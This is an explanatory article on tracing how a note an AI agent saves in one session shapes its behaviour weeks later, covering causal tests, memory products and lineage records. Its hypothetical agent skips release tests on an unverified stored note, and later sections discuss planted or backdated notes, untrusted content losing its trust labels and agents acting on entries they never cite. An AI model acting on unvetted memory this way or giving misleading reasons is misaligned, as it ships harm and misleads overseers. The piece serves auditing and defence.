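# Tracing how a memory written in one AI agent session affects behaviour in later sessions

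## How a note from one session reaches a later one

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a set of tools, the model requests actions such as opening a file or running a test, and the program carries them out and returns the results. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes, facts or summaries that they save while they work and read back in later runs, so users do not have to explain the same project twice. A wrong or badly worded note can therefore change what an agent does weeks later, even when nothing the user typed that day explains the behaviour.

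Tracing a behaviour in a later session means finding the stored item that influenced it, then the step at which a model selected that item for storage. This helps with ordinary debugging and with deciding what to repair. Deleting a note does little good if the agent would have behaved the same way without it, or if the model would write the same note again.

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent in session 12 reads a comment on an issue (an item in a project's list of bugs and tasks) and saves the note "payments integration tests are flaky; skip them before release". Integration tests check that parts of a program work together, and a flaky test sometimes fails although nobody has changed the code. Five weeks later, in session 57, a developer asks the agent to prepare a release. The agent skips the payments tests and ships a bug.

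### Sessions, context windows and activations

A session is one run of an agent that starts with a fresh context. The context window is the text the model can take in at once: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of its tool calls. In session 57, the model has no access to session 12 unless a program puts text from or about session 12 into the context window.

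Reopening an old conversation is different from carrying a note into a new one, although people often call both memory. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current designs, illustrates the difference with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. LangGraph's checkpoints save the state of one conversation so that it can resume after a crash or a pause, while its stores hold facts and preferences that other conversations can use.

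The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs a forward pass, which takes in the whole context. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the context, and the last layer yields a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Activations are different from the model's weights, which are set during training and stay the same from session to session unless someone trains the model further.

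### The write, manage and read loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Writing extracts an entry from what has just happened, such as the payments note from the issue comment. Managing decides what becomes of entries in the memory store, the files or database that hold them between sessions: whether to add, update or delete an entry, or leave it alone. Reading brings entries back into the context, where the model answers or acts with them in view. Du puts the loop into two equations, the first for the agent's action at step $t$ and the second for its memory afterwards:

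$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first equation, $x_t$ is the new input, $g_t$ the agent's current goals and $M_t$ its memory. The function $\mathcal{R}$ selects the part of memory the agent reads at this step. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, which turns these inputs into an action $a_t$. In session 57, $x_t$ is the request to prepare a release, $\mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t)$ includes the payments note, and $a_t$ is a test command that leaves out the payments tests.

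The second equation covers both writing and managing memory. The function $\mathcal{U}$ takes the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward-like signal $r_t$, and returns the new memory. In session 12 the input is the issue comment, and the new memory is the old one plus one line. Du stresses that in a well-designed system $\mathcal{U}$ also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

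Du counts the context window itself as working memory, so $M_t$ changes at every step within a session. When the session ends, the window empties and only the store remains. Applying the second equation repeatedly from session 12 onwards therefore gives the note's whole route to session 57. In each of the 44 sessions between them, $\mathcal{U}$ could have reworded the note, merged it with another or dropped it. Session 57 may read the original entry or a descendant entry, one that the system made by summarising, merging or rewriting earlier ones.

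Du points out that the equations also form a feedback loop. Actions determine what enters memory, and memory shapes later actions, so one bad write can pollute the store for a long time. For example, after session 57 the agent might save a second note, "released without payments tests, as usual". A later reader would find two entries that seem to support each other, although the second exists only because of the first.

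Memory as a whole changes what agents do. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that depend on one another across sessions, where replacing an active memory agent with one that relied only on a long context cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. This result compares agents with and without a working memory system over many tasks, but it does not measure the effect of any single entry, which is what an investigator of the payments bug has to judge.

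### Kinds of store

The simplest memory store is a folder of note files. A person can read the same notes the agent will read, and a program can load a whole file or search it for a word.

A second design keeps extracted facts as separate short texts and finds them by embedding search. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. At reading time, the program computes the embedding of a query and returns the few entries whose embeddings are closest to it. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the simplest and most widely used form of agent memory. Whether an entry reaches the context depends on the query's wording and on how close the other entries are to the query. Du notes that the user's own message often makes a poor query: "Why did that crash?" calls for a crash log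 from two sessions back, which may look nothing like the question. The payments note contains the word "release", which probably helps the program find it in session 57. A note that read "payments suite unreliable" might not have been retrieved.

Coding agents seem to tend toward the opposite approach. In *How AI Agents Actually Remember (Part 2)*, the blogger kenhuangus compared seven of them and found little use of embeddings. Each agent always keeps a small set of files in its context and searches a larger store on demand.

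Summaries that the system keeps rewriting are the hardest to trace because each pass replaces earlier text. Du describes a drift in which rare details disappear, so an instruction such as "never call the production database directly" may survive the first compression but be gone by the third. AAIF adds the opposite risk, that a mistaken conclusion may remain after the material it came from is gone. For example, a rewrite of the payments note could drop the reason ("flaky") but keep the instruction ("skip").

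The explanation for an entry also depends on what controls writes to the store. Du distinguishes fixed rules (summarise every so many turns, delete after so many days), models prompted to call memory operations as tools, and models trained by reinforcement learning to manage memory. With a fixed rule, a line of code may explain why an entry exists. In the other two cases, a model made a write decision, meaning it chose to store a particular entry in particular words, and the explanation has to account for that choice.

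### How current products write and load memory

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its memory in plain text files. People write CLAUDE.md files to give it standing instructions, and Claude writes its own notes, called auto memory, when it judges that information could be useful in a future conversation. These notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections, places to look things up, and project details that aren't in the code or its history. The payments note would fit the last group.

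An index file, MEMORY.md, lists the notes, and separate topic files hold the detail. At the start of each conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or the first 25KB of the index, whichever comes first. Claude opens topic files later with its ordinary file tools, when it needs them. So the payments note could have been in the context before the developer's first message, or Claude could have opened a file containing it partway through the session. If the note had been only on line 230 of the index, it would not have loaded at the start.

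The notes stay until a person or Claude edits or deletes them, so a five-week-old note would still be there. The transcript of the session that produced it might be gone, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after a retention period but exempts the memory files. Anthropic also warns that Claude treats loaded memory as context, not as enforced configuration, so the agent in session 57 could have read the payments note and still run the tests.

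The policy for writing notes changes between releases. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* listed debugging insights and architecture notes among what Claude saves. According to a later version of the page, Claude skips architecture and debugging fixes because it can work these out from the code. Anyone asking why an old note exists needs to know which version of the product was in use when it was written.

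Developers who build their own agents can get a similar store through Anthropic's programming interface. The worked example in Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation shows each step of the reading stage. A user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude requests a listing of the directory /memories, and the developer's application returns the file names. Claude then requests the file of customer service guidelines, the application returns its text with line numbers, and Claude drafts its answer with that text in the context. The application stores the files and carries out Claude's requests to create, edit, rename or delete them. The interface adds a standing instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else and to record progress along the way, so Claude has been prompted to write notes even when the user hasn't asked for any.

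OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes memories outside the working session. According to OpenAI's *Memories* documentation as of May 2026, users have to switch the feature on. Codex then waits until a conversation has been idle for long enough, extracts useful context in the background, consolidates it into local files and injects these memories into future sessions. The transcript of the working session may therefore show no decision to write a note. Developers can also assign one model to the extraction and another to the consolidation, so the model that wrote a note may differ from the one that did the work. Another setting excludes conversations that used web search or outside tools from memory. If the agent in the example had fetched the issue comment through such a tool with this setting on, Codex would not have generated the note.

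In ChatGPT, the manage stage can rewrite memories after they are stored. Its saved memories of 2024 relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system in June 2026, describes a background process that draws on many conversations and revises stored memories over time. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The user does not ask for this change, and the new sentence need not appear in any conversation. Users can read a summary of what the system has synthesised, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* help page, the summary may omit details that memory can draw on.

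### What crosses between sessions

As far as their makers document them, all of these designs pass only text from one session to the next. In Jiang and colleagues' formal account, memory affects behaviour through the content that the agent retrieves, while the weights $\theta$ stay the same. If the model in session 12 computed anything about how reliable the comment's author seemed, or how long the flakiness was likely to last, that information was in its activations, and it reaches session 57 only to the extent that the note's nine words express it.

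Gradients do not pass from one session to the next either. A gradient measures how a small change in a number inside the model, or in its input, would change its output. Developers compute gradients during training, and researchers compute them when analysing a model, but an agent at work normally computes none. The saved file contains no mathematical link between the output of session 57 and the computation in session 12.

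Model providers commonly store some of a model's intermediate values temporarily. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the serving system can reuse the values it computed for that text, which saves time and money. This prompt caching is not memory in the sense used here, because the reused values represent text that is in the new context anyway, and the model would compute practically the same values again without the cache. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's memory documentation describes a product that carries activations from one session to another as a form of memory. Such a product could still exist, since outsiders cannot inspect how ChatGPT works internally.

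Some research systems store memory in forms other than text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level memory from parametric memory, which is stored in weights, and latent memory, which is stored in a model's internal representations. Jiang and colleagues describe two systems whose memory has no readable wording. MemGen adds latent memory tokens to a model whose own weights stay frozen, and TokMem replaces long written procedures with trained memory tokens. An investigator who opened such a store would find numbers instead of the sentences that Claude Code stores.

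Two slower routes are worth checking before attributing a later session's behaviour to a note. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off, so an old conversation could in principle affect a later model through its weights. An agent can also change the project. If the agent had edited the release script in session 12 to leave out the payments tests, it would have skipped them in session 57 even with an empty memory store.

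### The two links to trace

The payments example has two causal links, and each needs its own evidence. The first runs from the write decision to the entry. The issue comment may have advised skipping the tests, or it may have complained about them and the model may have added "skip them before release" on its own. The second runs from the entry to the behaviour. The note may have led the agent to skip the tests, or the agent might have skipped them anyway because they were slow and the developer was in a hurry.

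The manage stage may have changed the entry during the five weeks between the two links. Tracing those changes requires a lineage record, a log that ties each entry to its sources, its later changes and the sessions that read it. Inspecting the model's activations can't replace this record, because sessions 12 and 57 are separate computations connected only by a saved sentence.

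## Stating the causal question before testing it

Whether the payments note caused the agent to skip the tests depends on which alternative the investigator compares it with. Session 57 could have started without the note, with a version that mentioned the flaky tests but didn't advise skipping them, or in a project where session 12 had never saved anything about payments. The agent might have behaved differently in each case.

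Statisticians write a causal effect as a difference between two assigned values. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, give the average causal effect as:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(m)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(m')]$$

For the payments case, let $m$ be the memory store with the note, $m'$ the store with some alternative in the note's place, and $Y$ equal to 1 if the agent skips the tests and 0 if it runs them. $Y(m)$ is the outcome when an experimenter sets the store to $m$, whatever it would otherwise have contained. Each expectation is then the probability that the agent skips the tests, and the difference between them is the note's influence. This difference is undefined until the investigator chooses $m'$.

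Forcing the value matters because ordinary records can be misleading. In Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's example, doctors tend to give one drug to sicker patients, so patients on that drug may die more often even if it is the better drug. Similarly, the agent probably reads the payments note mostly in sessions about releases, when developers are hurrying to meet a deadline. Comparing sessions that read the note with sessions that didn't would mix the effect of the note with the effect of the deadline.

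### Deleting a note now, or never having written it

An investigator can delete the payments note just before session 57 and run the session again. This shows whether deleting the note now would change the agent's behaviour, but it leaves in place anything the note has already produced. The store may hold descendant entries, such as a project summary that includes the note's advice to skip the tests, and an agent in an intervening session may have edited the release script because of the note. If the agent still skips the tests, the note could still be the original cause.

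*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the more demanding comparison. It counts the target information as forgotten only if the agent behaves like a hypothetical twin that received every input except that information. In the main tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters read a piece of information and then used it in an answer, and in some cases in a summary or a plan. When the researchers then deleted the memory record, the information still turned up in 86%, 97% and 100% of runs across three test suites, exactly as often as when they deleted nothing.

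They also had the agent choose between two nearly equivalent providers after the user had revoked a preference against one of them. Agents that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time, while agents that had seen it avoided the provider every time, even after the record of the preference had been deleted. Deleting the record therefore had no effect, but having seen the preference raised avoidance by 68 percentage points. None of the agents mentioned the preference, so searching their replies would not have revealed its effect.

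Yao and colleagues tested deletion within one running session, after the agent had already read the record. Session 57 starts with an empty context, so deleting the payments note beforehand should have more effect than deletion did in their tests. However, summaries can still carry information from one session to the next. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit of memory after only the raw records were deleted. With summaries of key facts remaining, the worst-affected layer of memory had a residue of 0.20 with Gemma and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini.

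Testing the "never written" question properly takes much more work. Yao and colleagues prove that the real agent and its twin are identical until the target information arrives. If it arrives at step $\tau$ of $T$, an exact reconstruction has to recompute $T - \tau + 1$ steps in the worst case. If each session counts as a step, the payments case would require rerunning 46 sessions, from 12 to 57. The replay also assumes that later inputs stay the same, so, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't cover human messages that would have differed. For example, a developer who had watched the agent run the payments tests for five weeks might have asked for something else in session 57.

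An intermediate option is to delete the note and the entries derived from it. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that follows a dependency graph from deleted memories to summaries and reflections, and distinguishes entries that depend only on the deleted material from entries with other sources. This brings the two questions closer together, but they still differ because, as *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) notes, an agent can also recover information through its tools. In the payments example, it could reopen the original issue comment.

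### Removing the text or changing what it says

Deleting a memory entry removes both its meaning and a block of text, and a model may respond to the mere presence of that block. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested the two effects separately with ReasoningBank, a memory system that stores short lessons from past tasks. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of web tasks, they found that removing the lessons lowered the success rate in all four. Replacing the lessons with corrupted text, irrelevant remarks or strings of symbols made little difference, and sometimes success rose slightly. Someone who ran only the deletion test would have attributed the benefit to the lessons' content, even though meaningless symbols gave nearly the same benefit.

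A replacement can also isolate one part of an entry. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite a suspect entry, removing the harmful instruction and keeping the harmless facts. The payments note would become "payments integration tests are flaky", and rerunning session 57 with it would test the advice to skip separately from the warning. The model might change more than it should, so *DriftGuard* discards cases where the instruction remains or the harmless content changes.

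Replacing a note with a corrected version measures a different effect from deleting it, because the correction can add new advice. For example, "Payments integration tests are flaky; rerun any that fail" contains an instruction that the agent wouldn't otherwise have had. Suppose the agent skips the tests in 80% of reruns with the original note, 30% with no note and 5% with the corrected one. The original note's influence is 50 percentage points compared with deletion and 75 compared with correction. Both figures are right, but 25 of the 75 points come from the new advice. I expect a team deciding how to repair the memory store to want the larger figure, but someone asking how much harm the note did should normally use the smaller.

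### One skipped test run, or how often the agent skips

The 80% and 30% in this example are rates over many reruns, but the developer has one bug to explain and wants to know whether the agent would have skipped the tests that day without the note. The rates alone give only a range for the probability that the note made the difference. Imagine 100 pairs of runs, where the two runs in a pair share the same random draws and differ only in the note. The agent skips the tests in 80 runs with the note and 30 without it. If the agent also skips with the note in all 30 of those pairs, the note made the difference in 50 of the 80 cases, or 62.5%. If the overlap is as small as possible, the agent skips both ways in only 10 pairs, and the note made the difference in 70 of the 80, or 87.5%. More reruns with fresh random draws would not narrow this range.

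Narrowing it requires an assumption about how randomness enters the model's choices. A common one is the Gumbel-max rule, under which the program adds a separate random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the rule to infer the random numbers behind an existing text, then regenerates the text with the same numbers after an intervention. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to choose between outcomes that the token probabilities alone leave undetermined. Under the rule, the observed token stays the same unless the intervention lowers its probability relative to another token's.

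If a single choice between two tokens had decided the payments case, the rule would give 62.5%, the bottom of the range. The drawback of the assumption, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, is that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model actually produced. Here the probability of a skip without the note would rise from 30% to 37.5% (30 of the 80 cases) purely because the agent did skip. A real agent also produces many tokens and receives several tool results before it skips a test. Claims about one past action are therefore weaker than claims about rates.

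Success rates can also hide a memory's effects, because gains in some tasks can cancel losses in others. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, changing the lessons barely affected overall success, but the agent failed some tasks with the lessons that it completed without them. In one, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. In its reasoning, the agent cited a lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, and it reported the wrong amount. Without the lessons, it opened the details and gave the correct $365.42. One pair of runs can't rule out chance, but it shows why an investigator should measure the specific behaviour as well as task success.

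The behaviour needs a definition. Pan and colleagues record changes in the agent's next action separately from changes in the outcome of the whole task. Without the note, the payments agent might choose a different test command and still ship the bug, perhaps because the tests don't cover it.

An entry's influence also depends on the request. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps a user plan dinner for a vegetarian colleague and stores "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later, the user asks about a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant filters out the beef dishes. The same entry should make no difference to a question about train times. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare answers with and without a candidate memory on requests where it should help, where it shouldn't matter, and where using it would be risky. They withhold the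 earlier conversation in both cases, which isolates the memory's effect but may overstate its influence in a session where other text contradicts it.

### Routes that bypass the memory

A causal graph has an arrow wherever one quantity can directly affect another. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, draw one for a conversation with a memory-equipped model. In round $r$, the user asks question $Q^r$, the available memory is $M^r$ and the model gives response $A^r$. An error in the previous response $A^{r-1}$ can reach the new response through the memory or through the user's next question:

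$$A^{r-1} \to M^r \to A^r \qquad\qquad A^{r-1} \to Q^r \to A^r$$

The graph has two more arrows into $M^r$. One comes from the previous memory, because old entries persist, and the other comes from the previous question, because the user's words can also enter the store. In the payments example, the agent in session 12 may also have told the developer that the tests were flaky. If the developer remembers this five weeks later and asks for "just the quick checks", deleting the note would not change the request.

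An agent that works on files needs more arrows than this. Writing $F^r$ for the project files and keeping $\theta$ for the weights, the additions are:

$$A^{r-1} \to F^r \to A^r \qquad\qquad A^{r-1} \leftarrow \theta \to A^r$$

An edited release script is an example of the file route. The weights are a common cause of the responses in both sessions. A model that learned in training to skip flaky tests could write the note in session 12 and skip the tests in session 57 without relying on the note. The note would then be another product of the same tendency, and deleting it would not stop the model from skipping the tests.

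Zhao and colleagues found tasks where knowledge from training seemed to be enough. On two question-answering benchmarks with 100 questions each, Qwen3-32B answered 62 and 48 correctly with its stored experience, 65 and 43 with the stored examples emptied, and 63 and 47 with the lessons emptied. Each test emptied only one kind of experience, so the results don't show how the model would do with none. An investigator of the payments bug should include a run with no memory at all, because a skip in that run must have a cause other than memory.

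### Separating memory from the user's next question

To separate the two routes in their graph, Xiao and colleagues replace one response in a conversation with either a correct or an erroneous version. The versions differ in a single claim and otherwise match as closely as possible. One program uses the response to update the memory, and another uses it to generate the user's next question. Since the programs are separate, the experimenters can give each a different version, which produces four trajectories:

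| Trajectory | Version used to update memory | Version used to generate the next question | Equivalent in the payments example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $cc$ | correct | correct | no note, ordinary request |
| $ec$ | erroneous | correct | note, ordinary request |
| $ce$ | correct | erroneous | no note, request for "quick checks" |
| $ee$ | erroneous | erroneous | note and request for "quick checks" |

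Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call this an edge intervention, in which one variable takes different values along different arrows. It is rarely possible with people, since a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception, and software agents seem to qualify for the same reason.

After the intervention, each trajectory runs on by itself. For an outcome $Y$ measured $k$ turns later, Xiao and colleagues define a total effect, a memory-path effect, a question-path effect and an interaction:

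$$\mathrm{TPE}(k) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ee}(k)] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}(k)]$$

$$\mathrm{PE}_M(k) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ec}(k)] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}(k)]$$

$$\mathrm{PE}_Q(k) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ce}(k)] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}(k)]$$

$$\mathrm{PIE}(k) = \mathrm{TPE}(k) - \mathrm{PE}_M(k) - \mathrm{PE}_Q(k)$$

A negative interaction means the two routes together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the error never appears on the clean trajectory, but appears in 90% of conversations when it enters through memory and 30% when it enters through the question. With both routes open, the rate can't exceed 100%, so the interaction is at most $1.0 - 0.9 - 0.3 = -0.2$. Overlapping memory entries can mask one another's influence in the same way.

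The path effects are easy to misread because they describe only how the error got in. On trajectory $ec$, the corrupted memory can change the next response, which can change the user's following question. By turn 12, the "memory-path effect" may include a good deal of influence that travelled through the user's questions.

### How long the error lasted

Xiao and colleagues built 144 dialogues of 15 turns, divided equally among six kinds of remembered information, such as preferences, plans and routines. They introduced the error at turn 3 and followed it for the remaining 12 turns. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct, gave the answers. A larger Qwen model played the user and judged the results.

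They measured four outcomes. The judge checked whether the error was still in the memory, whether it appeared in the natural answer to the user's question, and whether it appeared when a probe asked about the fact directly. The fourth outcome compares the probabilities that the model assigns to an erroneous answer $a_{\mathrm{err}}$ and a correct answer $a_{\mathrm{cor}}$ to the probe question $q_k$, given the memory $M(k)$:

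$$Y_P(k) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\frac{\log P(a_{\mathrm{err}} \mid q_k, M(k))}{|a_{\mathrm{err}}|} - \frac{\log P(a_{\mathrm{cor}} \mid q_k, M(k))}{|a_{\mathrm{cor}}|}\right]$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|a|$, keeps longer answers from scoring lower just for their length, and the factor $1/\ln 2$ converts the result to bits. A positive value means that the model leans towards the error, even if it never states the error.

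The total effect on natural answers fell from 0.584 one turn after the error to 0.040 after 12 turns for Qwen, and from 0.642 to 0.067 for OLMo. For Qwen, the number of extra dialogues containing the error fell from 73 to 5, out of 125. The other outcomes lasted longer, so a direct question can still bring out an error that has almost disappeared from ordinary conversation. One turn after the error, the effects on the direct probe were already larger than those on natural answers, at 0.944 for Qwen and 0.767 for OLMo. The effect on answer probabilities at that point was 2.726 bits per token for Qwen, which means the average per-token probability of the erroneous answer rose about 6.6-fold relative to the correct one.

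The memory path contributed more than the question path to stored errors, probed errors and answer probabilities. Restoring the memory partway through also removed more of the error than restoring the conversation did. The interactions were mostly negative or close to zero. These patterns don't seem to depend much on the judge. A second model, GLM-5.2, rejudged all 35,280 yes-or-no outcomes and agreed on 91.9% of them. It found fewer errors overall, but all 72 total effects kept their direction.

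The rate of decay is harder to generalise to other agents. In the main experiment, the system revised its memory after every turn, so it had 12 chances to lose the error. Xiao and colleagues also tested a store that kept each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three that shared the most words with the query. With that store, the effect on memory stayed high throughout. A payments note in a text file that nobody rewrites would probably persist too.

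These results all come from single dialogues. The simulated user could see the recent conversation when writing each new question, but the developer in session 57 may never have seen session 12. A real user might also notice the error and correct it, so the question-path figures depend partly on how the simulator behaves. The outcomes measured were false statements in answers, and an agent that repeats a false claim may not act on it.

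The selection of dialogues also limits the findings. Xiao and colleagues kept a dialogue only if the correct response left the error out of memory and the erroneous response put it in, which left 125 of the 144 dialogues for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. This rule fixes the total effect on memory at 1.0 one turn after the error. It also means the results don't measure how often a model stores its errors, so a model that stored one in ten could produce the same curves as a model that stored all of them.

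## Recording what was written, changed and read

To rerun session 57 without the payments note, a developer has to know what the memory store held that day, what the note said and which model read it. After five weeks the transcripts may be gone, and if a background job wrote the note, they may never have included the step that produced it. A team that wants to trace its agent's notes therefore has to start a lineage record before anything goes wrong.

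### What to log

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, recommends storing the following for each write: the source type, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the operation that produced it, the evidence behind it, a confidence value and the update history. It also recommends distinguishing raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions. The payments note may mix two of these. The claim that the tests are flaky comes from the issue comment, while "skip them before release" may be the model's own inference.

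To explain why the model wrote an entry, the log needs the full prompt of the call that wrote it, the model version and the sampling settings, as well as a link to the source. In session 12, the model read the comment together with its standing instructions, the conversation so far and any older notes in its context, and any of these could have prompted the advice to skip. If a background job writes the entry, the log needs that job's prompt. Full prompts often contain private data, so the team also has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

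Each later change should create a new version, with the old text kept and the operation that changed it recorded. For each read, Wang and colleagues recommend storing the query, the entries it returned, their sources and relevance scores, whether each entry was still valid, and links to the claims, tool calls and memory updates that followed. A program may retrieve ten entries and drop four to save space, so the log should also include the exact text that entered the context.

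For the payments note, the record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Event | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Source, session 12 | A comment on an issue, which the agent fetched through the issue-tracker tool. The commenter is outside the team, so the label is "external" |
| Write, session 12 | Full prompt and output of the call that wrote the note, model version, sampling settings. Entry 41, version 1: "payments integration tests are flaky; skip them before release" |
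| Change, session 31 | A cleanup job compared entry 41 with a newer note about slow tests and left both alone. The job's prompt and model version |
| Retrieval, session 57 | Query: "prepare a release". Results: entries 41, 12 and 77, with similarity scores |
| Context, session 57 | Full prompt, including entries 41 and 12, and model version. The program dropped entry 77 to save space |
| Action, session 57 | A test command without the payments tests, three tool calls after entry 41 entered the context. The agent's stated reason: "known flaky" |

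A program can log all of this as it happens, but it can't log that the note caused the skipped tests. Wang and colleagues sort links by how they enter the record. The running program records instrumented links, such as the one between entry 41 and the context of session 57. Declared links are the agent's own reports, such as its stated reason for skipping the tests. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because a model may cite a text it didn't use or act on an entry it never mentions. A person or a model adds inferred links afterwards. The causal link from the note to the skipped tests is inferred, because supporting it takes an experiment, such as a counterfactual run, or a method that tracks how information flows through the agent.

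So the record shows which entries could have influenced the agent, which helps rule out the others. If an entry never entered the context in session 57, the agent can't have acted on its text in that session. The entry might still have had an indirect effect, through a summary that drew on it or an edit to the release script, but the log of earlier reads helps narrow down those possibilities too. If the agent read only two of the 300 notes in a store, a developer would start by testing those two.

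### How lineage gets lost

Updates can remove the details that connect an entry to its origin. *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Mem0, an open-source system in which a model extracts facts from messages and then decides whether to add, update or delete entries. One entry said that the user had a new tennis racket from a shop downtown. An update changed it to an entry about improving the user's game with a new racket and dropped the shop. In another case, the system overwrote a visit to a car show with the date of a different visit, so two events became one. GPT-5.4 compiled these examples from automatic diagnoses, so some details may be wrong, but the before-and-after texts show that an update can discard a source.

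Even if the system lists the 20 notes that a job merged into a project summary, the list doesn't show which note contributed the advice to skip the payments tests. To show that, the job would have to record the sources for each sentence, or keep its full prompt and output so that someone could compare them later.

Some systems let a model decide which old entry a new one replaces. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) criticises one existing design's links between new and old entries because they have no confidence value or audit trail, so a wrong link silently corrupts the chain of versions. For example, a message saying "the checkout tests are stable now" might become version 2 of the payments note. Anyone following the chain would conclude that the team had withdrawn the warning about payments.

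Labels can disappear when a session ends. Fides, a security system for agents, labels data by how far the agent should trust it and restricts what untrusted data may influence. It keeps the labels in the running program's state, which is lost when the session ends. When Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested documents that an agent stored in one session and retrieved in another, the label was missing in 101 of 110 cases (91.8%). In the same tests, Fides worked well within a single session, and its designers didn't build it to label a memory store. The figure therefore describes one defence outside its intended use and is weak evidence of how often agents in general lose their labels.

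Ahad and colleagues then wrote the label into the stored document's metadata, where it persisted in all 55 demonstrations. They acknowledge that this fix can fail when an agent summarises an external document and saves the result. The summary may get an internal label because the agent wrote it, so a stranger's comment about payments tests could look like the team's own release policy.

People who use a finished product usually can't see the full record. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* quotes release notes from January 2026, according to which any past chat ChatGPT used to answer a question would appear as a source. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* describes a Sources list that can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails, but warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". A memory's absence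 from the list is therefore weak evidence that it had no influence. Shared conversations don't include the list, so a colleague who receives a link can't check it.

Older memories may have no link to the conversations they came from. OpenAI said in an earlier announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that memories weren't linked to specific conversations, and that a memory remained after the user deleted the chat it came from.

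### Stores that keep their own history

Some memory systems keep part of the lineage inside the store. Graphiti holds memory as a graph, with entities as nodes and facts as links, and keeps a trace of the facts that newer information has invalidated. If someone fixed the payments tests in week three, that trace could show that the store had once listed them as flaky. A-MEM links notes into a network and keeps a log of how the notes evolve. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also mentions TierMem and MemOS, which attach source anchors, versions or other lifecycle data to their entries.

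*MoM* (2026), short for "memory of memory", builds the whole memory around such information. The system keeps a ledger of where its contents came from, and a fixed set of operations uses the ledger to maintain a current state. The agent can then look up whether a claim still holds, as well as the claim itself. With the payments note, the agent would look up whether the tests are still flaky before skipping them.

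Detailed bookkeeping can take a lot of computation. *Agent Zero Memory* describes a system that makes a series of model calls for every message to extract entities and facts, work out dates and invalidate old information. In an independent evaluation, the system used more than 600,000 tokens to process a single conversation from LoCoMo, a benchmark for long-term memory. That is roughly 36 times the average length of the benchmark's conversations, which is about 16,600 tokens.

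Anyone who can rewrite the notes can usually also rewrite a history kept in the same store. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found no mention of signatures or other protection against later changes. This weakness may not matter to a team debugging its own agent, but it matters more if the team suspects that someone planted the payments note and backdated it.

### A watermark in the write decisions

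Zhang and colleagues designed MemMark for cases where the logs are gone and someone may have edited the store. Whoever edited the store could also have forged a field such as "written by the release agent in session 12", so the field proves little. MemMark instead hides a signature in the choices the memory system makes as it writes.

Many of these choices have several acceptable answers. The system could update one of two similar notes, link a new note to one of several old ones, or choose between wordings with the same meaning. At each such choice, MemMark asks the model for several plausible answers (four by default), with a preference weight for each. For the payments note, the answers might include "skip flaky payments tests before release" and "payments tests are flaky; leave them out of releases". A program then picks one, using a random-looking number that it computes from a secret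 key and the context. It picks each candidate with the probability that the model's weights give it:

$$\Pr[\hat{c}_t = c \mid \pi_t, K] = \pi_t(c)$$

Here $\hat{c}_t$ is the program's pick at decision $t$, $\pi_t(c)$ is the weight of candidate $c$, and $K$ is the secret key. The equation describes the average over many contexts. In any one context, the key determines the pick, so someone who holds the key can repeat the calculation and check the result against the store. One match could easily be luck, but a long run of matches would be very unlikely with the wrong key.

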